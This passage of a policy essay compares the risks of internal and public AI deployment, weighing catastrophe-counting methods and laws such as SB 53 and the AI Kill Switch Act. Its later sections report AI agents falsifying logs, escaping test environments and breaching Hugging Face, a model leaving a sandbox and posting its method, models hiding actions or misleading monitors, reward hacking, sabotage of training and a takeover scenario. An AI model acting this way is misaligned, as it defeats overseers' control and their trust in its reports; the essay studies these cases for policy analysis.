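Radiation protection uses the same kind of sum. *Murdering Statistical Lives...?* (Linnerooth, 1982) describes how specialists add up doses across a population, so that one large dose to one person counts the same as a thousandth of it to each of 1,000 people. But Britain's radiation protection board argued for spending more to avert each unit of dose when the people exposed received high doses. It was willing to prevent fewer deaths overall to protect the people at greatest risk.

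### Users and bystanders

TU Delft describes a proposal to tolerate higher risks for people who choose them, which Dutch flood experts developed from accident statistics. It would allow a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100 for mountaineers, 1 in 10,000 for car drivers and 1 in a million for neighbours of a factory who get no benefit from it.

If chatbot users resemble drivers and the potential victims of a laboratory accident resemble the factory's neighbours, the tolerable risk is 100 times higher for users. The Dutch figures limit the risk to each person and don't weight deaths. But if they were used as weights, 1,000 deaths among users would count the same as ten among bystanders, which would make internal deployment look much worse.

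But users' consent is often doubtful. A 15-year-old who talks to ChatGPT about the meaning of life has not agreed to a risk the way a climber has, and neither has someone whose delusions the chatbot is feeding. Many victims of public models never used one, including the women in Grok's images and the targets of AI-assisted theft. It is also hard to say who benefits. Bystanders to internal research may gain from new medicines or repaired software, and people who use a chatbot every day are also bystanders to the developer's experiments. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) notes that a small group often bears the risk of a project while a different group benefits. Internal deployment could put everyone at risk of a catastrophe, while the company would receive most of the immediate benefit.

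The Dutch limit on the risk to people living near a chemical plant would also rule out a catastrophic risk, even with no extra weight given to large accidents. If internal deployment had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone, each person on Earth would face 100 times the risk that the limit allows.

### When tiny probabilities dominate

There is a serious objection to including the worst cases in the sum at all. If extinction would mean the loss of 130 trillion lives, a yearly chance of one in a trillion has an expected toll of 130 lives a year. A large enough estimate of the future population, perhaps including settlements on other planets, would make even the smallest chance outweigh every death that chatbots could cause, so the scenario with the most extravagant stakes would decide every ranking. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) presents the problem as a joke about a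 mugger who has forgotten his weapon. He promises his victim a reward so enormous that even a minute chance he is honest makes it worth handing over the wallet.

One reply is that the problem comes from allowing unlimited losses. If the loss cannot exceed 8.2 billion deaths, a one-in-a-trillion annual chance of it adds at most about 0.008 expected deaths a year, which is too small to dominate the comparison. *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* (Ayres and Sandilya, 1986) derives a general version of this limit. It shows that maximising expected utility, as analysts usually do it, caps what a society should sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe, and that the cap shrinks in proportion to the probability. Ayres and Sandilya saw this as a weakness because it can make prevention look like a poor investment. The same method has therefore been criticised both for justifying too much spending on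 remote disasters and for justifying too little.

Another reply is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), chose about one in two quadrillion for himself. But the result depends on how one divides up the risk. A chance of 1 in 2,000 a year is well above Buffon's cutoff, but it is about 1 in 730,000 a day, which is well below it, so a company could dismiss the danger by assessing it one day at a time.

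Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every rule for weighing small probabilities against large stakes has implausible consequences. Suppose someone who can save one life for certain is offered a 99 per cent chance of saving a million instead. Most people would accept. Each further offer multiplies the number of lives by a million and the probability by 0.99. Each swap looks sensible, but after 2,000 of them the chance of saving anybody is about 1 in 500 million. To avoid that outcome, one must either refuse one of the swaps, which seems absurdly timid, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

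The tiny-probabilities objection is a good reason to dismiss an argument that rests entirely on one chance in a trillion, but the dispute about internal deployment does not depend on chances that small. The median answer in the survey of AI researchers came to roughly 1 in 2,000 a year. Aircraft designers have to take far smaller chances seriously, because safety rules allow a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion flight hours. The objection gives no reason to ignore one chance in 10,000, although critics may still doubt that anyone can estimate it.

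### Which rankings change

The rules differ most in how likely a catastrophe has to be before internal deployment becomes riskier than public deployment. The table gives the break-even probability under each rule, again assuming that public use causes 1,000 deaths a year. The probabilities are for catastrophes that start inside a company, beyond those that public deployment would cause.

| Way of counting | Catastrophe kills a million | Catastrophe kills everyone |
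| --- | --- | --- |
| Death toll to the power of 0.84, from the road-accident survey | 1 in 110 a year | 1 in 210,000 |
| Expected deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8.2 million |
| Buchak's rule with $r(q) = q^2$ | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 16 million |
| Deaths of bystanders count 100 times those of users | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 820 million |
| Expected deaths, with 130 trillion future lives | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 130 billion |
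| Death toll squared, from the Dutch rule | 1 in a billion | 1 in 67 quadrillion |

Someone who puts the chance that internal deployment kills everyone at 1 in 20,000 a year should rank it as the greater risk by every method in the table, including the one most tolerant of catastrophes. The argument from scale then fails even if they accept the fourth premise. At 1 in 100 million a year, the ranking depends on the method, with public deployment riskier by the first three and internal deployment riskier by the other three. At 1 in a trillion a year, only the squared death toll still puts internal deployment first, and few people would want to defend that formula at such a scale.

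For a catastrophe that kills a million people, the measures give different rankings at much higher probabilities. At a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, public deployment is the greater risk both by expected deaths and under Buchak's rule. Only a strong view about consent or mass death would reverse that ranking.

Some catastrophes, perhaps including biological attacks, are more likely to start with a public model. For those, none of these rules supports the case against internal deployment. The two sides can agree on how to weigh a catastrophe and still disagree about whether it would start with a public or an internal model.

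## What laws and company safety frameworks count as serious harm

American state laws and AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set their thresholds by severity, so they apply to disasters above a certain size. The European Union's rules rely more on reach, meaning how many people or businesses use a product. The choice of measure affects which harms a rule covers and how well it covers internal deployment.

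### California's single-incident test

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a policy database's copy of the enacted text, defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and significant danger that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The danger can come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model.

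The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides in a year, the deaths would not count under the definition, because each would be a separate incident with one death and the definition does not add incidents together. A single poison gas attack that killed 51 people would count. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. Lowering it to 50 did not change whether the suicides would count, and lowering it to two would not either.

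SB 53 probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that encourages users' despair, even if a lawyer argued that the incident was one faulty update that reached every user in the same week. The law doesn't define "incident" on its own, which leaves room for that argument, but the harm must also come from conduct on the law's list. Encouraging despair is not helping with a weapon or evading control, and although encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, it is not one of the four crimes listed.

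The list also leaves out much of the misuse of public models. In several of the worst AI-assisted thefts that Anthropic has described, a person directed every step, so the cyberattack clause would not cover them even if they had cost more than $1 billion. The definition also excludes Grok's sexualised images and a chatbot's influence on an election. SB 53 therefore matches the concerns of people worried about internal deployment more closely than its general wording suggests.

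California addresses suicide in another law, SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The state has put psychological harm under consumer protection and catastrophes under SB 53. This division is reasonable, but it makes SB 53 misleading as a ranking of AI's harms.

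### What companies must report about internal use

SB 53 covers internal deployment because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's "use" of a model. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

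The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If a company used a model in-house for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, about two rounds of summaries would be due before the public saw it.

The duty has some weak points. It covers "any assessment" a company carries out, but SB 53 doesn't prescribe how thorough an assessment must be. A company can also set a different schedule, as long as it is reasonable and the company tells the state in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so the public learns much less about internal deployment than state officials do. When a company releases a model, by contrast, it has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

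Under SB 53, giving outsiders a model to use counts as deployment, even if only a few people get access. Giving Anthropic's cybersecurity partners access to Claude Mythos Preview would therefore count if they mainly used it to find flaws in their own software. Giving a model to outside testers does not count if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. It also requires summaries on internal use every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so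 a model built and used entirely in California could be exempt.

The original bill for New York's RAISE Act had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

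### Company thresholds are much higher

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An accident that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would not meet OpenAI's definition. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, used similar figures but counted only harm that would not have happened without the model.

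OpenAI's definition has no single-incident requirement, so several thousand separate suicides could reach the number. Other parts of the framework would probably still exclude them. OpenAI tracks a danger in its top tier only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy once it arises. Suicides linked to chatbots would struggle to meet the last two conditions. People died by suicide before chatbots existed, and a company that notices a problem can usually change the model before most of the harm has happened. (It can't bring back the people who have already died, but the condition concerns whether anyone can stop the harm in time.)

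Under this version, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. Those tests are separate from the framework's severe-harm categories.

OpenAI's framework covers important agents that only its staff use, if they are a substantial advance in capability. A model at the "high" level needs strong safeguards before release, while a model at the "critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to restrict Astra to more secure research environments fits the rule for "critical" models, and is an example of a severity threshold affecting a model before the public could use it.

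### Why persuasion dropped out of one framework and entered another

In its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model would reach the top level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories.

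OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025. It said it would address the problem through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. That September, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing "additional expected harm at severe scale". That phrase combines the two measures, because expected harm can come from many small effects while "severe scale" sets a minimum size.

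OpenAI has a decent argument, because the experiments on political persuasion show that a model's reach matters much more than its skill. A framework that tests a model's abilities before release would give the same result whether a chatbot had 1,000 users or a billion, so it measures this risk poorly.

However, OpenAI's substitutes are weaker at dealing with a political lean in ChatGPT's ordinary answers. The campaigning ban and the investigations target users who set out to persuade others, and they would not detect such a lean. The behaviour rules forbid the model from steering users towards an agenda, but a small lean would not trigger a fixed consequence, such as a delayed release, as reaching a capability threshold can.

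### Reach in European law

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with *systemic risk*. It defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model and the people who use their products.

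The European Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer trained it with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It can also designate a model below that threshold based on seven criteria, which include the model's reach and its number of registered end users. The Act presumes high reach when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

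An unreleased model scores close to zero on these two criteria. If only its developer uses it, it has at most one business user, or 0.01 per cent of the threshold. It could still qualify because of the computing power used to train it, and for the largest developers computing power is likely to matter more than the number of users.

Qualifying alone does not trigger the duties, which fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Much of what AI companies do internally is hard to classify under this test. An agent that writes code for ChatGPT might be essential to the product, while one that runs exploratory experiments might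 not be. Pistillo's paper on internal deployment and the AI Act sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal deployment, along with the exemptions that count against them.

In the Hugging Face breach, two models attacked the company together. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, so its developer already had duties covering it, but the research model that did most of the damage may have fallen outside the rules because it was never meant for release.

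Once the Act applies, it covers scattered harm more readily than SB 53 does. A single death, or serious harm to one person's health, counts as a serious incident if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. A thousand suicides could therefore be 1,000 reportable incidents, though someone would have to establish the link in each case. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives developers 10 days to report a death, 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It also requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks.

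The EU's Digital Services Act bases its strictest duties more directly on reach, applying them to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess their services' effects on elections, public health, minors, gender-based violence and mental wellbeing, so the law covers most of the public harms that SB 53 leaves out. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the same law into X's use of Grok.

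A developer whose 5,000 employees all lived in the EU and used an unreleased model would need 9,000 times as many to reach the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users. But the Act also covers the algorithms behind a large platform. If X used an unreleased version of Grok to decide which posts people see, X would have to assess the risks even if no user ever talked to the model, and the relevant reach would be the platform's audience.

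The test counts users, so it misses bystanders such as Hugging Face. A tool for designing pathogens could have only 200 expert users and still endanger millions of people.

### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have covered the Hugging Face breach?

California's Office of Emergency Services said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach because it "did not meet the threshold". Jonathan Snow of the office told this to a legislative hearing, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September 2026. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death, a bodily injury or the $1 billion in damage used to define catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt, and the cost was almost certainly far below that.

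It was arguable whether the fourth kind of incident in SB 53 had occurred. This kind covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law exempts deception during tests, but only tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and some of the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. The dispute should therefore have been about whether their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which SB 53 leaves open.

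The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act has lower thresholds but a broader exemption. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a "covered incident", with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, but the draft is dated 13 July, before the breach became public (*Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced*, Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

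The bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists four kinds of incident. Checking the breach against each gives a mixed result:

| Kind of covered incident | Does the breach fit, ignoring the exemption for tests? |
| --- | --- |
| Sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down | No known case |
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage | Almost certainly not |
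| Concealing an ability, intention or action from monitoring | Probably, because agents falsified their logs |
| Loss of control, including pursuing a goal the developer did not intend | Probably |

All four kinds must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concluded that the bill wouldn't cover the breach, while TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* said only that the breach might not qualify. TechRepublic's more cautious reading fits the text better. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and one could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely argue that the phrase covers a set of 898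 prepared tasks.

The exemption matters most for early warnings. In May, OpenAI staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission. If that had been a covered incident, the bill's 15-day deadline would have required a report by mid-June, nearly four weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Exempting tests makes sense because developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour without filing a report each time. If the exemption ended when a model affected a system outside the test, developers would keep that freedom but would still have to report the breach.

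It is also unclear whether the bill would apply to unreleased models. It covers companies that make a covered technology available to third parties and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous year. If "such technology" means AI systems of that class, the bill would cover OpenAI for everything it runs. If it means a particular system, an unreleased model would be exempt because it would have no customers or revenue.

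Unlike SB 53, the bill could cover suicides. Its death threshold applies to a system's "conduct" and doesn't require the deaths to come from a single incident, so ten separate suicides that a court attributed to the same chatbot might meet it. Proving that the chatbot caused them would be difficult, for the same reasons that attributable harm is hard to estimate.

Other proposals would cover internal tests more directly. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, counts loss of control as a critical safety incident with no minimum death toll or dollar amount, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's author, who is not a lawyer, thinks this includes any model that breaks out of its test environment.

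In November, a report from California's government recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing during training as well as deployment, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues also think California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents (*Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

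### How each rule treats the three kinds of deployment

| Rule | Measure | Main threshold | Public deployment | Limited release | Internal deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Severity | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Published risk assessments | Same, unless access is mainly for testing | Published framework, and confidential summaries every three months |
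| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Severity | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with more state control over the schedule |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Severity | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards from the "high" level | Probably the same | Major agents covered, with safeguards during development at the "critical" level |
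| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Severity, with expected harm for manipulation | "Severe scale", with no number | Safety review | Probably the same | Large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Capability and reach | $10^{25}$ operations, or designation using criteria that include 10,000 business users | Covered | Probably covered if customers are in the EU | Disputed |
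| Digital Services Act (EU) | Reach | 45 million monthly EU users | Platforms and search engines above the threshold | Almost never | Only where a model helps run a covered platform or search engine |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Severity, plus loss of control and concealment at any scale | 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage | Covered for large companies | Covered for large companies | Unclear, and structured tests are exempt |

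## How internal use and public release change each other's risk

A company uses the same models, or closely related ones, both publicly and internally, so a decision that lowers the risk from one deployment often raises the risk from the other. The comparison so far leaves this out because it totals the two risks separately.

### How the two risks are linked

Staff use internal models to help build public ones, by writing code, generating training data and grading the answers of models in training, so a fault in an internal model can end up in a product. Delaney and colleagues worry mainly about sabotage, by an employee or by the model itself. A saboteur could poison the AI-generated text in the training data or corrupt the automatic graders that reward a model during training. The damage could build up over several generations of models and be hard to detect.

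Suppose internal agents have a 1 per cent chance each year of introducing a flaw that raises every user's yearly chance of serious harm by one in a million. With a billion users, the expected number of serious harms is

$$0.01 \times 10^9 \times 10^{-6} = 10 \text{ a year}$$

These ten victims equal the total number of internal victims in the earlier example of a billion users and 10,000 employees. Counting victims would attribute all ten to public deployment, although the mistake happened inside the company. The billion users are the strongest point in the argument from scale, but here they make internal mistakes more harmful.

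Public use also reveals faults that a developer's own tests miss. Users, doctors and lawyers documented how GPT-4o reinforced delusions, and newer models reinforce them much less often in simulated conversations. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, but a model that only staff can use doesn't get this scrutiny from outsiders.

Withholding a model prevents public exposure to it, but widens the *internal-public gap*, the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and its best public one. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would also help competitors. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and kept for its engineers.

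The size of the gap depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the delay. If some measure of ability doubles every $T$ months, and a company releases each model $d$ months after its staff start using it, the best internal model is ahead by a factor of

$$G = 2^{d/T}$$

AI Frontiers cites an estimate by METR that the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, a six-month release delay like GPT-4's means the internal model can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the public model can. If internal models sped up research enough to halve the doubling time, the same delay would raise that ratio to 3.3. The gap between internal and public models could therefore grow even if a company kept its release schedule unchanged.

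A gap between internal use and public release can also protect people. AI Frontiers calls this time an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use a new model to fix flaws before attackers get one as capable. This works only if outsiders who can fix the flaws have access to the model during the delay.

### The argument against delaying release

AI Futures Notes makes the fullest case against a wide gap in its July 2026 post, *Beware delaying public deployment*. The post is mainly about takeover, in which an AI system, or a small group using one, seizes control of the world. It describes a simplified cycle:

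1. A company uses an AI internally, and the AI helps to build a stronger successor.
2. The company releases the successor. If the successor has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does so. If not, the company uses it internally to build the next model, and the cycle starts again.

According to the post, checking models carefully just before release would be too late, even though the catastrophe happens after release, because the goals of the model that takes over depend on the goals of the internal model that did the research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, with goals people did not intend. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, years after the last good chance to prevent it.

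The author's concession to the argument from scale, that a direct takeover needs less capability after release, is plausible, because a public model could act through millions of customers' accounts and computers. Let $\theta_{\text{pub}}$ be the capability a model needs to take over after a typical release, and $\theta_{\text{int}}$ the higher capability it needs to do so from inside the company. If a model with bad goals has capability $C$, withholding it prevents a direct takeover when

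$$\theta_{\text{pub}} < C < \theta_{\text{int}}$$

Below this range, the model can't take over even if the company releases it. Above it, withholding the model doesn't help.

The author doubts that a company could keep such a model inside for long. The model might hide its goals during tests, or outmanoeuvre the people who decide on its release. Competition would push the company to sell something so useful, and the model might escape or a thief might copy it. A withheld model that keeps doing AI research can help build a successor above $\theta_{\text{int}}$, so withholding it gains time only if the company also limits what the model does.

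Delaying public release has other drawbacks. If the public and most officials see only weaker models, they may not realise how fast the technology is advancing. Only a small group can use the strongest systems, and outside safety researchers have to study and work with inferior ones. The author thinks limited release brings only a small part of the benefit of public release, because it does less to show what a model can do or to make society aware of it.

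Misuse is one of two serious counter-considerations the author raises. A company could avoid releasing any model that advances the public frontier, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. The author accepts that this might be the best strategy against catastrophic misuse for a few years, but it would take discipline and cost a lot of revenue. If a much stronger model suddenly became public, society might be less prepared than if it had seen each improvement in turn. The tradeoff may also differ between threats. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but refusing dangerous biology requests hinders defenders less than refusing dangerous cyber requests.

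Release also helps rivals with their own AI research, which the author calls plausibly the biggest downside. Competitors can use a public model to do research, or train their own models on its outputs. Both would make dangerous AI arrive sooner and shrink the leader's lead, leaving it less time to be careful. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this, and notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research.

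The argument is more convincing as a case for restricting internal use than as a case for early release. If internal models determine the goals of later ones, developers have a strong reason to restrict and monitor internal use. They have a reason to release early only if outsiders would notice bad goals that the developer had missed, or would use the model to make society safer. A model that can deceive its developer can probably deceive customers too. The author is also far from confident, and allows that delaying release could be a useful first step towards delaying internal use.

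### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's strongest model of early 2026 is the best-documented case of a company using a model widely internally while withholding it from the public. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it kept a model out of its staff's agentic tools for 24 hours. A small group ran about a dozen quick assessments in that time and found no sign of consistent bad goals. Internal use began on 24 February.

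The check missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes a few dozen significant incidents during internal deployment, nearly all involving early versions. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. When another researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, it stopped similar jobs for everyone. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions took an action they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it.

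Anthropic says that when it first deployed the model internally, it didn't know how much risk it was taking. It found the worst behaviour only by monitoring internal use, because the 24-hour check included too few of the long tasks where such behaviour appears. It then changed the training and saw no equally severe misbehaviour in the final version. Small pilots with outside partners had turned up no serious incidents. Anthropic therefore learned how to prevent the incidents from the same internal use in which they happened.

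The AI Futures author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, but releasing the February version would have given customers a model with these faults. The author would presumably reply that none of these faults posed a significant risk of global catastrophe, which is the risk the post is mostly about.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, mainly because the model could attack major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require this restriction. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, which limited them to defensive security work. Willison quoted Anthropic's plan to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, and thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

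The extra time seems to have been useful. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by 2 June, when the company added about 150 organisations. Progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, report and fix the flaws. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need access to the best tools, so the programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

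Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. That limits how long one company's restraint can protect anyone. In August, OpenAI restricted its own model Astra because of its hacking ability, so at least one rival may have caught up sooner than Anthropic expected.

On 2 June, Anthropic also said that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had moved from treating such a model as too disruptive to release. Anthropic seems to have been able to move so fast because of how it set the filters. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that requests on some sensitive topics go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in less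 than 5 per cent of sessions. To release the model sooner, the company accepted that the filters would block some harmless requests. It also gave a small group of defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed.

Fable's release lasted less than a week. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled the models worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day. By then, Anthropic had added a filter to block attempts to exploit software flaws (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

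The new filter is an example of a release leading to better defences, but it came after a government order and is little evidence of how well ordinary users find faults. The order also shows that internal use and public release are hard to separate. The AI Futures author thinks the order may have delayed some internal use too, perhaps because many of Anthropic's staff are foreign nationals.

For 105 days, from 24 February to 9 June, Anthropic's staff used a Mythos-class model while the public had no access to one. Anthropic wrote in April that it was using the model broadly, often with wider permissions and less human involvement than earlier models. Delaying public release reduced the risk of public misuse, but Anthropic did not reduce its internal use to match.

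### The November debate over withholding models

By November 2026, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could ever safely release their newest models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to control them in tests. Some staff thought these problems were fixable. Others wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or to stop training new ones.

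The sources were mostly concerned about control. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for getting around its safety rules if cheating earns a higher score. Some of the most advanced internal models had also hidden their reasoning, or written a misleading version of it for the monitors. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

These are good reasons to withhold a model from the public but poor reasons to keep using it internally. A model that deceives its monitors is already a danger inside the company, where it may have access to training systems. Anthropic made a similar point in its reply to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

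OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. If they slow only releases, the gap will grow. Anthropic's delay affected development itself, which is the kind of delay the AI Futures author prefers. (OpenAI's chief scientist has separately proposed limits on AI development across the industry, and Sam Altman praised the proposal.)

There is still a reasonable case for using a model only internally. A company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than a billion users, and it can switch off a model that nobody outside depends on. If the AI Futures takeover thresholds are right, a model that would be dangerous in public might be manageable inside the company, at least for a while.

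The public could benefit from a model without having access to it. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and anyone can use the result. Some people Mills spoke to would like companies to offer products for science, business and other fields while keeping their strongest models to themselves. That would share many of the benefits, but a few companies would still decide what the rest of the world could do with the technology.

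Like the staff who want to stop training, the AI Futures author thinks that a model too dangerous to use either internally or publicly might also be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

### Choosing what to do with the next model

A company with a new model has to decide when to release it and how freely its staff and agents can use it. The table compares four combinations of these choices against a common pattern, in which staff use a model freely for several weeks before the company releases it. Restricted internal use means limiting who can use the model and keeping it away from AI research and training systems.

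| Choice | Risks that rise | Risks that fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release promptly, unrestricted internal use | Misuse before defenders have fixed flaws, faults that reach customers, faster AI research by rivals | Concentration of power, a society unprepared for new abilities |
| Release promptly, restricted internal use | The same, plus losing the lead to a less careful rival | The same, plus misuse by staff and flaws passed to successor models |
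| Withhold, unrestricted internal use | Misuse by staff, concentration of power, unnoticed flaws passed to successors, a sudden jump in ability at a later release | Misuse by the public, faults that reach customers, help to rivals |
| Withhold, restricted internal use | A less careful rival taking the lead, slower work on defences, faults that outsiders would have found | Misuse by the public and by staff, flaws passed to successors |

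Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview came closest to withholding a model from the public without restricting internal use, although the Glasswing partners had limited access. Rules that apply only at release encourage companies to do this. The AI Futures author worries that making developers liable for the harm their products cause would have the same effect, since internal use seldom harms anyone directly.

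OpenAI came closer to the fourth option with Astra, but other models took up most of the spare computing capacity. Restricting one model may therefore not slow a company's research much.

If a model can nearly or fully automate AI research, the AI Futures author would prefer that the company release it before using it for that research. No developer seems to have tried this. A company that did would give its rivals a research tool it wasn't yet using itself, so the policy would probably need a law or an agreement among developers to last.

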